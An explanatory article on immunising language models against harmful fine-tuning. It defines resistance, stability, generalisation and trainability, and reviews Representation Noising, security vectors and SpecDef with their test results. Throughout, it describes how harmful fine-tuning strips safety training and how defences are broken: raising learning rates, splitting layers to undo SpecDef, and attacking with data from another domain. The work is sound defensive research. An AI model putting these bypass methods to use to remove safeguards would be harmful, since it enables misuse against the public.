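# What a good model immunisation method must achieve, and how evaluations test it

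## What model immunisation is and which properties are asked of it

Model immunisation is a group of techniques that change a machine-learning model before release so that later attempts to train it towards harmful behaviour fail or require too many resources, while harmless use remains possible. Most of the work discussed here concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, although researchers have also immunised image generators and image classifiers. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as a model that is harder to fine-tune towards a target task but keeps its general capabilities and can still adapt to benign tasks. A method can meet one of these demands by failing another, so researchers judge an immunised model on a list of properties, each time comparing it with the base model, which is the same model before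 immunisation.

### Fine-tuning and who gets to do it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights. For each training text the computer calculates a loss, a number that is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. It then works out the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One such shift is a training step:

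change in weights = −η × gradient of the loss

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. A step normally uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset that teaches a particular task or style of answering. It takes far fewer computing resources than pre-training, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces them further by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added weights.

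People outside the company that built a model can fine-tune it in two ways. If the model has open weights, anyone can download it and train it on their own machines. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million monthly downloads by the paper's count. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs do not help much either, because a user who holds the weights can switch them off.

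The alternative is a fine-tuning service, where the customer uploads a dataset and the company trains the model on it and hosts the result on its own servers. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which customers choose the data but not the training procedure or its settings, and the company may inspect and filter what they upload. Immunisation takes place before any fine-tuning, so it can be used for both open weights and fine-tuning services. It matters most for open weights, because the developer cannot intervene after release.

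### Why fine-tuning undoes safety training

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually fine-tune it to refuse dangerous or illegal requests. Harmful fine-tuning is further training, after release, on data chosen to produce the behaviour the developer wanted to prevent, and it takes very little data. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. They then posed new harmful requests from three test sets and had another language model, GPT-3.5, rate each answer from 1 to 5. None of the answers received the worst rating before the attack, but 23% did after training on ten examples and 47% after training on a hundred.

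The attack barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) that covers general knowledge across many subjects. Zhou and colleagues measured 45.8% before the attack, 46.1% after ten harmful examples and 45.9% after a hundred. An attacker therefore ends up with a model that is about as knowledgeable as the original but far more compliant with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on benign datasets also weakens safety training, though to a lesser extent, so the damage can occur without bad intent.

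The evidence that harmful fine-tuning works is much stronger than the evidence for why it works. A safety-trained model gives low probability to harmful answers, so its loss on them is high. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this makes harmful behaviour easier to acquire, since large errors produce large corrections. Another possible reason is that safety training changes the model only superficially. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects evidence that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of an answer, that it depends on a small fraction of the network's neurons, and that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pre-training. On this account, the harmful knowledge remains behind a thin layer of refusals. The account may not hold everywhere. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, judges the evidence compatible with it in selected models and settings, but warns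 that this does not show that training after the pre-training stage changes only style.

### What the attacker has

Most of this field starts from the list of properties that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) set out in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They begin by describing the attacker. In the case that concerns them most, the attacker holds the weights and can change anything about the model or its training, including the architecture, the loss, the learning rate and the number of epochs. The attacker also has enough harmful data for the attack, but lacks computing power or the money to rent it. This limits the number of training steps to fewer than it would take to train a comparable model from scratch.

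Immunisation depends on the assumption that the attacker cannot build a capable model alone, because changing the released weights won't stop someone who doesn't need them. Rosati and colleagues rely on controls on computing hardware to stop attackers who can build their own. They also consider only supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies prompts together with the desired answers, and set aside reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering without any training, are a separate problem, since immunisation assumes the model already refuses harmful requests.

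The budget also determines what a defender can realistically aim for. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and practical defences can at best make the process sufficiently onerous. If that is right, it is more useful to ask how long an immunised model's safeguards hold, and against which attacks, than whether the model is safe.

### The four conditions

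Suppose a developer replaced all the weights of a model with random numbers before releasing it. No attacker on a small budget could turn the result into a competent assistant for fraud, so the model would pass every test of resistance. It would also be worthless. Milder forms of the same thing are a real hazard in this research, because damaging a network is one of the easier ways to make it hard to train. Rosati and colleagues worried that, without clear conditions, researchers might present as effective some defences that "completely ruin model capability", or that fail as soon as an attacker brings different data. They ask an immunised model to meet four conditions:

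- Resistance: harmful fine-tuning never pushes the model's harm score *h* above a threshold φ that the defender has set, or does so only after more training steps than the attacker can afford.
- Stability: without any further training, the immunised model does about as well on harmless tasks as the base model.
- Generalisation: the resistance also holds against harmful data that the defender did not use during immunisation.
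- Trainability: the immunised model learns new harmless tasks about as well as the base model, in about the same number of steps.

The random-number model satisfies the first and third of these and fails the other two, which is the reason for testing them together.

Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional because a model nobody can fine-tune is still protected against harmful fine-tuning, but they want researchers to test for it anyway. Companies and scientists download open models largely to adapt them. If immunisation prevents that, many people with harmless purposes will have a reason to look for ways to undo it, and the defence may not last long. Trainability could therefore matter a good deal for resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

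### Where the list came from

The idea of defending a model by making attacks more demanding predates the list. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed task blocking, which aims to make harmful fine-tuning so demanding that an adversary would rather start from scratch, while the model stays useful for desired tasks. They distinguished between the data and the computation an attacker needs. In the ideal case, the released model gives an attacker no advantage over a network with random weights, either in how much it learns from a small dataset or in how much computation it needs to reach a given performance.

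Their small experiment measured only how much data an attacker would need. It used BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, and a collection of professional biographies with gendered pronouns removed. The goal was to keep the model good at identifying a person's profession while making it useless for identifying their gender. During immunisation, the algorithm repeatedly simulated an attacker by taking several fine-tuning steps on the gender task, then adjusted the model's starting weights to make the simulated attack fail. A second term in the loss maintained performance on professions. The researchers then attacked the model themselves, making 50 attempts to find good training settings for each dataset. The immunised model learned to identify gender hardly better than a randomly initialised one, whatever the amount of data. A simpler defence, which removed gender information from the model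 without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect on the attack.

That design includes resistance and a form of stability, but mostly omits trainability. Rosati and colleagues credit Henderson and colleagues with having shown trainability, but Henderson and colleagues leave preserving fine-tunability to future work. They did fine-tune the blocked model on professions, with good results, but cautioned that the comparison favoured their method because immunisation had already included that task.

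Zhou and colleagues came closer to the full set of measurements. Their method trains a small set of LoRA weights, called security vectors, on 100 harmful examples until the model readily gives harmful answers with the vectors attached. The defender then attaches the vectors while the model is trained on a customer's data. Because the model with the vectors already reproduces the harmful answers, the loss on them is low, and training barely shifts the model's own weights towards giving them. Afterwards the defender detaches the vectors, and the model goes back to refusing.

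The experiments tested separately whether the model picked up harmful behaviour, whether it could still learn something else, and whether it kept its general ability. The harmful training data did not overlap with the 100 examples used to make the security vectors. The most severe test mixed 1,000 harmful examples with a new harmless task, memorising invented personal profiles and reciting them in a fixed format. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave answers that received the worst rating to 54% of harmful requests, compared with 0% when security vectors were used. With the vectors, the model scored 100% on the profile task, compared with 97% without them, and its MMLU score was almost the same either way.

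These results are good on every count, but they depend on the defender running the training, because an attacker who has downloaded the weights can train without the vectors. Immunisation research mainly adopted the way of testing, from which Rosati and colleagues took their stability condition and much of their trainability test.

### A later version with three requirements

Papers divide the properties differently. Huang and colleagues reduce the list to two conditions, resistance and stability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, use three requirements. Primary utility means the immunised model still performs its original task. Harmful inadaptability means an attacker cannot derive a useful harmful model from it by any feasible strategy. Benign adaptability means an ordinary user can still adapt it to unrelated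 tasks, ideally as well as they could adapt the base model.

Primary utility is close to stability, and benign adaptability is close to trainability, although Li and colleagues do not call it optional or ask that learning take a similar number of steps. The larger difference is that Li and colleagues include generalisation in harmful inadaptability instead of listing it separately, and they broaden it. Rosati and colleagues define generalisation only in terms of data, with the attacker's examples differing from the defender's. They do recommend testing attacks at many learning rates, but as part of measuring resistance. In the threat model of Li and colleagues, the defender knows neither the attacker's data nor the attacker's training method, and the attacker may even alter the released weights before fine-tuning. A defence that holds only against the attack it was built for therefore does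 not meet the requirement of harmful inadaptability.

Existing methods can fall short of the stricter wording. Li and colleagues took four immunisation methods for image models and changed one element of the attack at a time. Protection weakened substantially, and in many cases the immunised model relearned the harmful capability nearly as well as the base model. The four-part list shows where such a defence fails, since a method can resist the attacks it was designed for and generalise badly to others. Resistance and generalisation are therefore worth separating when reading results, even if a developer about to release a model cares only about the combination.

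### A first worked example

Rosati and colleagues end their paper with a small demonstration of how to measure the conditions. They say the results are not robust, but the demonstration is useful because it brings all the measurements together and because the way it goes wrong is instructive.

The base model is again Llama-2-7b-chat. The harmful data are 380 question-and-answer pairs drawn at random from BeaverTails, a public dataset in which people ask, for instance, how to steal from a cash register and receive real advice. The authors trained on 300 pairs and tested on the other 80. They first scored the unmodified base model on each measure.

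| Property | Test material | Measure | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 80 BeaverTails questions kept out of training | mean harm score *h*, rated 1 to 5 by GPT-4 | 1.22 |
| Stability | 100 English samples from RedPajama | loss | 3.87 |
| Trainability | ViGGO: 300 training and 200 test examples | ROUGE-1 | 0.1 |

On the harm scale, 1 means that the rater strongly agrees an answer is harmless and 5 that the rater strongly disagrees. The base model averages only 1.22 because it refuses most of the questions, and the authors adopted that score as their threshold φ. An immunised model passes if, after the attack, it is no more harmful than the original was before it. RedPajama is a public reconstruction of the text on which Meta pre-trained the Llama models, so a rise in loss there would suggest that immunisation had damaged the model's ability to handle ordinary language. ViGGO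 requires the model to turn a sentence about a video game into a list of labelled fields, such as the title, the year of release and the platforms, which it cannot do without training. The capability score *u* is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with the correct answer. It starts at 0.1, which leaves plenty of room to measure learning.

To immunise the model, the authors trained it on this loss:

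loss on refusals − 0.1 × loss on harmful answers

Training minimises the whole expression. The first term falls when the model gives more probability to refusals, which the authors generated with the base model and checked by reading. The second term is subtracted, so the expression also falls when the model gets worse at predicting harmful answers. The formula has no term for ordinary text or for learning new tasks, and it sets no limit on how bad the model may become at predicting harmful answers.

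The attack was ordinary fine-tuning on the 300 harmful pairs for one epoch (75 training steps), with a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of four. Immunisation had used the same settings and also lasted one epoch.

After the 75 steps, the immunised model's harm score was 1.22, exactly at the threshold, so it counts as resistant. Its loss on the RedPajama samples stayed steady through immunisation, which meets the stability requirement. However, the immunised model failed to learn ViGGO, so it counts as having lost trainability.

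The sample outputs make the resistance look less impressive. Before the attack, the immunised model refuses a harmful question in good English. After 25 steps of harmful training it gives no answer, and after 75 steps it produces strings such as "a the the whole of your own". Such text gets a low harm score because it contains no advice. The authors describe the result as a self-destructing defence, though they prefer the word immunisation partly because a defender may want the model to keep working after an attack. The stability measurement could not reveal this problem because the stability condition applies to the model as released, before anyone trains it further. A network that stops working under further training would also explain the failure on ViGGO, but the authors do not test this.

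They acknowledge the other weaknesses. A run of 75 steps is far too short to establish how many steps the defence can withstand, and they claim neither indefinite resistance nor resistance for a known number of steps. Nobody had validated the use of a language model to rate harm, apart from its earlier use by Zhou and colleagues. They consider loss on a reference text, even a very large one, too weak a test of stability. They tested only the easiest form of generalisation, in which the training and test questions come from the same dataset. By the paper's own definition, it is doubtful that they tested even that, because the defence and the attack appear to have used the same 300 pairs, and only the questions for scoring were new.

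The most damaging caveat is that the defence failed at learning rates above 8 × 10⁻⁵, where the model learned the harmful behaviour. The authors tried four values between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴, and the only one they list above 8 × 10⁻⁵ is 1 × 10⁻⁴, which is a quarter higher than the setting at which the defence held. Changing the learning rate means editing one number, and the authors remark that an attacker would probably experiment with it. They concluded that their loss was not a viable baseline even for comparing future methods.

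## Resistance, and how a test decides that it has failed

The resistance condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* has a strong and a weak form. Let *h*(*t*) be the model's harm score after *t* steps of harmful fine-tuning. A model has strong resistance if this curve never rises above the defender's threshold φ, however long the attacker trains:

*h*(*t*) ≤ φ for every *t*

Weak resistance only requires the curve to stay at or below φ for as long as the attacker can afford to train. If the attacker's budget pays for *T* steps, the condition is:

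*h*(*t*) ≤ φ for every *t* up to *T*

Suppose a defender sets φ at 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the immunised model's harm score develops like this under attack (the numbers are invented):

| Training steps | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score *h* | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

An attacker limited to 2,000 steps gets the score no higher than 0.09, so the model has weak resistance against that attacker. It lacks strong resistance, because the score reaches 0.31 by step 4,000. Doubling the attacker's budget is therefore enough to defeat the weak resistance too, and a claim of weak resistance means little unless the budget is given with it.

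### What an experiment can establish

If the researchers had stopped this test at step 2,000, they would have seen a nearly flat line and no sign of the later rise. Every experiment ends at some step, so none can show that a curve stays below φ for ever. "Immunization against Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks" concludes that strong resistance has to come from theory. It suggests either a mathematical bound on how many samples an attacker needs to undo the defence, or cryptographic methods that stop anyone from modifying the weights without authorisation.

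Two years later, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, still found no existing method with a theoretical guarantee. Their own method, SpecDef, provably slows down an attacker who trains the released model as it is. It multiplies some singular values of the weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input) and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The loss then curves so steeply that training is stable only at learning rates too small for the model to learn anything. But the paper also proves that an informed attacker can undo this. Splitting each layer into *k* layers reduces the largest singular value to its *k*-th root, so *k* = 4 turns 10,000 into 10. SpecDef therefore provides only weak resistance, which an attacker can overcome by letting the model's size grow in proportion to *k*.

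Weak resistance is also easier to disprove than to confirm. One attack that succeeds in 500 steps is enough to show that the defence can be broken in 500 steps. When an attack fails after 2,000 steps, a better attack, or the same one with different settings, might still succeed in 50. Evaluators can therefore become more confident in a defence only as a wider range of attacks fails against it.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends first varying the learning rate and the amount of training (samples or epochs). The learning rate should range from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin the model. Batch size and the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matter but are harder to specify. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) ran 26 attacks on its biosecurity models, each with 500 training steps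 by default. The attacks differed in optimiser, learning rate, dataset, batch size and whether the attacker trained all the weights or only a small set of added weights. There is no common standard. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, because papers choose different attacks, threat models and metrics.

### How Representation Noising works

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) gives a new defence a much fuller test than the small demonstration that accompanied the four conditions. The defence adds a third term to the demonstration's two-term loss to fix a weakness in it.

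A language model processes text in layers. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next, and these activations are the model's internal representation of the text. When the authors compared weights before and after immunisation, they found that the two-term loss had changed mainly the last layers. The earlier layers still represented harmful text much as before, which may be why an attacker could recover the behaviour quickly. Representation Noising tries to remove the information from every layer. Its loss is:

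*L* = ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

As before, training raises the term with the minus sign and lowers the others.

- ℓ_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless answers. In the main experiments these are refusals of the same questions that appear in the harmful data, so this term preserves the model's ability to refuse in good English.
- ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers. The authors calculate it at every layer by feeding that layer's activations straight into the model's output stage, which shows how well the harmful answer could be predicted from that depth. They average over the layers and take the logarithm, since the term can otherwise grow until it dominates the others.
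- ℓ_noise is the distance between the activations that harmful answers produce and random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. If the two became indistinguishable, the activations would carry no information about the text.

The harmful answer and the refusal share a question. The noise and ascent terms exclude these shared tokens because the model must still understand a harmful question to refuse it.

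The paper's equation attaches α to the noise term and β to the ascent term, but its step-by-step algorithm does the reverse. This makes the reported settings, α = 1 and β = 0.001, ambiguous for anyone reproducing the method. One appendix describes β as controlling the amount of noising, which favours the algorithm's version, but another implies the opposite.

The new noise and ascent terms both seem necessary, because removing either one brought the harm score after the strongest attack in the main comparison back above 0.7. It also matters which layers immunisation can change. With the first ten layers frozen during immunisation, even the weakest attack raised the score to 0.73, whereas freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference.

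It is less clear that the harmful information is gone. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's activations whether a text is harmful, did significantly worse on an earlier version of the immunised model, with β = 4, than on the base model. With β = 0.001, the setting behind the main results, their average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the base model, which was not a statistically significant difference. Yet in a separate comparison of settings, β = 4 failed against the strongest attack, with a harm score of 0.65. The version that resisted attacks therefore showed little sign of having lost the information.

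The paper also derives its loss from a theorem about how likely training is to reach a given set of weights. The derivation drops some terms from an earlier theory and gives no minimum number of training steps, so it does not establish strong resistance.

### The resistance results

In the main test, the authors immunised Llama-2-7b-chat for one epoch on 10,000 pairs of harmful answers and refusals from BeaverTails, then attacked it for one epoch with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. A classifier scored the model's answers to 300 questions that had not appeared in training, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1.

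| Model | Before attack | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Two-term loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Security vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
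| Representation Noising | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

At the strongest setting, the base model reached 0.73, while the model immunised with Representation Noising reached 0.12. No other method in the comparison resisted all six attacks. Security vectors did well against the weakest attacks but reached 0.66 at the strongest setting, even though that method lets the defender control the attacker's training run.

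A second task, continuing toxic text, gave similar results with only 351 training examples and four epochs. The base model's toxicity score rose from 0.24 to between 0.40 and 0.74, while the immunised model started at 0.17 and ended between 0.00 and 0.07.

The main comparison favours the defender because the defence trained on the same examples that the attacker later used, which the authors describe as the best case. They report little change with fresh examples from the same dataset, but the defence failed when the examples came from a different dataset.

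The attacks were stronger than some in earlier work. The authors had first tried a 100-example attack modelled on that of Qi and colleagues, but it raised the base model's score only from 0.04 to 0.06 on their classifier. Almost any defence would have looked successful against it. An attack's failure on an immunised model is evidence of resistance only if the same attack works on the base model.

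### Where the threshold goes

Whether a harm score of 0.12 counts as resistance depends on the threshold φ. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* describes two ways to set it. The strict threshold is the base model's harm score before any attack, which is 0.05 here. The paper's demonstration used this one. Under the lenient threshold, the immunised model only has to end up less harmful than the base model does after the same attack, which means scoring below 0.73 here. The authors do not regard meeting only the lenient threshold as an actual defence, but they accept it as an early research goal for difficult datasets.

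Representation Noising meets the lenient threshold in all six attacks but never the strict one, since its lowest score after an attack is 0.08. It misses by little compared with the base model's score of 0.73, and a defender might reasonably tolerate 0.15. But the defender has to choose the threshold φ before the test, or φ will be set to fit the method's results.

### What the harm score measures

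The choice of harm measure can also change the verdict. To check their classifier, Rosati and colleagues scored the same answers in three other ways. The results are again for the strongest attack. The last column shows the result of applying the strict threshold to each measure.

| Measure | Base model, before attack | Base model, after attack | Representation Noising, after attack | At or below strict φ? |
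|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.12 | No |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, 1 to 5 | 1.23 | 4.27 | 1.81 | No |
| Perspective toxicity score | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 | Yes |
| OpenAI content moderation score | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | Yes |

Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, detects abusive language. A guide to picking pockets can be harmful without containing any, so even the attacked base model scores only 0.18. The OpenAI tool barely detects the attack. By either measure, harmful fine-tuning would hardly seem to be a problem. Perspective is better suited to the toxic-text task, where the wording itself is harmful.

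The classifier and the judge agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The classifier learned from about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, is 0.87 out of 1. It is cheap to run but specialised to one dataset. A model judge can handle any kind of question, but the authors considered it poorly validated, and they put the cost of one evaluation with an earlier GPT-4 judge at about 25 US dollars.

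Neither measure tests whether an answer would help a criminal. The network with random weights, which ought to be nearly useless to an attacker on a small budget, scored 0.82 after the strongest attack, higher than the attacked base model. The paper explains that, given enough examples, the network just mimics the harmful text in the dataset.

The opposite error, a low harm score for broken text, is more common with immunised models, as in the two-term demonstration. After an attack, an immunised Qwen model answered a question about stealing corn with "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". In the paper's wider range of learning rates, the immunised Llama model scored 0.00 for harm at both 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, but the authors mark these runs as disfluent.

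Researchers disagree about how to count a collapsed model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* follows Henderson and colleagues in counting it as a success for the defender, and stops the test once the model is twice as bad at predicting text by the paper's chosen measure. One argument for this is that a broken model is no use to the attacker. But the attacker still has the original download and can start again with gentler settings, so a collapse at one learning rate is weaker evidence of resistance than a fluent refusal.

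### How much the attacker has to pay

Weak resistance concerns how many steps a defence lasts. The scores above don't include this number, but the paper contains enough to estimate it. At the batch size of 8 reported for the experiments, one pass through 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, the defence survived one pass, but the authors found successful attacks with two, so the breaking point lies between 1,250 and 2,500 steps. An appendix on costs mentions a batch size of 4, which would double both figures.

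The authors estimate that one pass takes 26 minutes and that renting the necessary hardware costs about 1.40 Canadian dollars an hour, which is enough time for two passes. Any attacker who can obtain 10,000 harmful examples can presumably afford that, so at this learning rate the model does not have weak resistance against a realistic budget. At a higher learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, one pass was enough, raising the harm score to 0.74.

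The results also depend on the seed, a number that makes the random choices in training repeatable. The published figures come from seed 42. With seeds 7 and 17, the harm scores after the strongest attack were 0.75 and 0.77, no better than without a defence. Another passage in the appendix contradicts the table by describing seed 17 as holding up well. Either way, the 0.12 comes from one favourable run, although the authors say they did not select the seed for its performance. They acknowledge the sensitivity and caution that the method is not yet a comprehensive defence.

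These are 2024 results on Llama-2, and later tests found far less resistance. In one, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues counted the training steps Llama-3.1-8B needed to score above 60% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the model needed about 33 steps with Representation Noising and 10 without. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also warns against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

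### A relative measure of resistance

Some researchers avoid choosing φ and report how much worse the attack works on the immunised model than on the base model. Their measure is the similarity gap ratio, or SGR, which came in with IMMA, an immunisation method for image generators. Li and colleagues use it to compare methods:

SGR = 100 × (*U*_base − *U*_immunised) / *U*_base

Here *U* is performance on the harmful task after the attack, so a high *U* is good for the attacker. For an image generator, *U* might be the similarity between the model's pictures and those of an artist whose style the defender wants to protect. An SGR of 100 means the attacked immunised model scores zero on the harmful task, an SGR of 0 means it does as well as the attacked base model, and a negative SGR means it does better.

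Rosati and colleagues do not report SGR for Representation Noising, but it can be calculated using the harm score as *U*. At the strongest setting it is 100 × (0.73 − 0.12) / 0.73, or about 84. If the immunised model had still scored 0.12 but the attack had raised the base model's score only to 0.24, the SGR would be 50, even though the immunised model would be just as harmful.

The ratio is particularly unreliable when the attack barely works on the base model. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the base model reached 0.14 and the immunised model 0.16. The attack was too weak to teach either model much, yet the difference of only 0.02 gives an SGR of −14, which makes immunisation look as though it backfired.

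The same thing can distort comparisons between methods. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, recognising dishes in photographs stands in for the harmful task. A method called CondNum reduced accuracy after the attack from 47.67% to 45.52%, and another called CLAMP reduced it from 29.48% to 27.99%. CLAMP's reduction was smaller in percentage points (1.5 against 2.2), but its SGR was higher (5.1 against 4.5) because the base model in its test was less accurate to begin with. The gap in SGR is too small to rank the two methods.

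The SGR also depends on the scoring scale. With the GPT-4o-mini scores, the 84 for Representation Noising becomes 100 × (4.27 − 1.81) / 4.27, or about 58, for the same answers. The judge's scale starts at 1, so even a perfectly harmless model has a *U* of 1 and cannot reach an SGR of 100. Subtracting 1 from both scores before calculating the SGR gives 75.

A positive SGR means only that the immunised model has met the lenient threshold. To apply the strict one, a reader needs the harm scores themselves, including the base model's score before the attack.

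## Does resistance extend to harmful data the defender never had?

A defender has to immunise a model without knowing which data an attacker will use. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore defines generalisation with two sets of harmful data that have no examples in common:

*D*_harm, *D*′_harm ⊂ *D*_harmful, with *D*_harm ∩ *D*′_harm = ∅

Here *D*_harmful is all the data that could teach the behaviour the defender wants to prevent. The defender immunises the model using only *D*_harm, and the attacker then fine-tunes it on *D*′_harm. The model passes if it still shows at least weak resistance.

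The formula doesn't specify how much the two sets differ, so the paper distinguishes two cases. In-domain generalisation is resistance to different samples of the same kind of harm, as when the defender and the attacker have different sets of toxic comments. Cross-domain generalisation is resistance to a different kind of harm. The defender might immunise the model against toxic comments, and the attacker might then train it to answer questions about committing crimes.

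Some papers use "generalisation" to mean something else. *Antibody* (2026), which presents a defence for fine-tuning services, reports results under the heading "generalization to different fine-tuning datasets", which Nguyen and colleagues also use. *Antibody* varies the customer's harmless task, for example from classifying film reviews to solving maths problems. Good results of this kind show that a defence is compatible with several harmless uses, but they are not evidence that it would stop unfamiliar harmful data.

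### Three ways to withhold data

The simplest design splits one dataset at random, immunises with one part and attacks with the other. Researchers can make the test harder by shrinking the defender's part. The size of the smallest immunisation set that still protects the model measures the defence's sample efficiency. Sample efficiency matters because harmful data can be scarce and risky to produce. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* gives the example of fraud, where a good dataset of fraudulent messages might help fraudsters. Representation Noising also needs a matching refusal for every harmful answer, which adds to the work of building the dataset.

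A second design withholds a whole category of harm from the defender. For example, the defender might immunise on every category in BeaverTails except animal abuse, and the attacker might train only on that category. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats this as a modest form of cross-domain generalisation, but Rosati and colleagues call such attacks in-distribution in the Representation Noising paper. Their description is reasonable because the questions in BeaverTails all derive from one earlier collection and a single language model wrote the harmful answers, so a withheld category still resembles the others in format and style.

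The base model must already behave safely in the withheld category, because otherwise there is no safe behaviour to protect. Rosati and colleagues gave up on testing malicious code because the base models did not refuse to write it. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), which used withheld categories to study ordinary safety training, similarly left out copyright questions because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them.

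The most demanding design immunises a model on one task, such as continuing toxic text, and attacks it with another, such as answering harmful questions. The subject, format and source of the data all change, so if the defence fails, the experiment can't show which of these changes was responsible.

### What Representation Noising generalises to

Rosati and colleagues used all three designs. For the random split, they immunised Llama-2-7b-chat on 5,000 BeaverTails examples and attacked it with 5,000 others. For the withheld categories, they kept five of the 14 types of harm out of immunisation and attacked with 1,000 examples of each. These are the harm scores after attacks at the highest of three learning rates, 8 × 10⁻⁵:

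| Data kept from the defender | Base model | Representation Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Crime | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Toxic language | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The immunised model had scored 0.11 after an attack using 1,000 examples that the defender also had, so withholding a category made very little difference. The same was true at the lower learning rates, where no score exceeded 0.12.

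A few details weaken the result. The attacks on withheld categories used 1,000 examples, whereas the strongest attack in the main comparison used 10,000. The authors do not make clear whether they withheld the five categories together or one at a time. If they withheld one at a time, the defender still had examples of violence when crime was missing, and the two categories overlap. The authors also do not say whether the score of 0.00 for sexually explicit material reflects safe answers or broken output.

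The sample-efficiency test also kept the defender's and the attacker's examples separate. With 1,000 immunisation examples, the defence failed against five of six attacks, with scores between 0.60 and 0.73. With 2,500, scores stayed at 0.12 or lower for five attacks but reached 0.68 for the strongest. With 5,000, the strongest attack scored 0.00. One weaker attack is listed at 0.4, which could be a misprint for 0.04, since every other figure in the table has two decimal places. The number of immunisation examples needed therefore depends on the attack.

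Most of the protection disappeared when the task changed. The next table shows harm scores at three learning rates, using Perspective's toxicity rating for toxic text.

| Immunised on | Attacked with | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Toxic text | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
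| Nothing | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Immunising on BeaverTails made the model more vulnerable to the weakest toxic-text attack, which reached 0.63, compared with 0.40 without immunisation. A model immunised on toxic text, however, fully resisted the weakest BeaverTails attack and partly resisted the next. The settings also differed, so these results don't show that toxic text is the better material for immunisation. The paper's standard recipe for toxic text uses four epochs instead of one and different weights on the terms of the loss.

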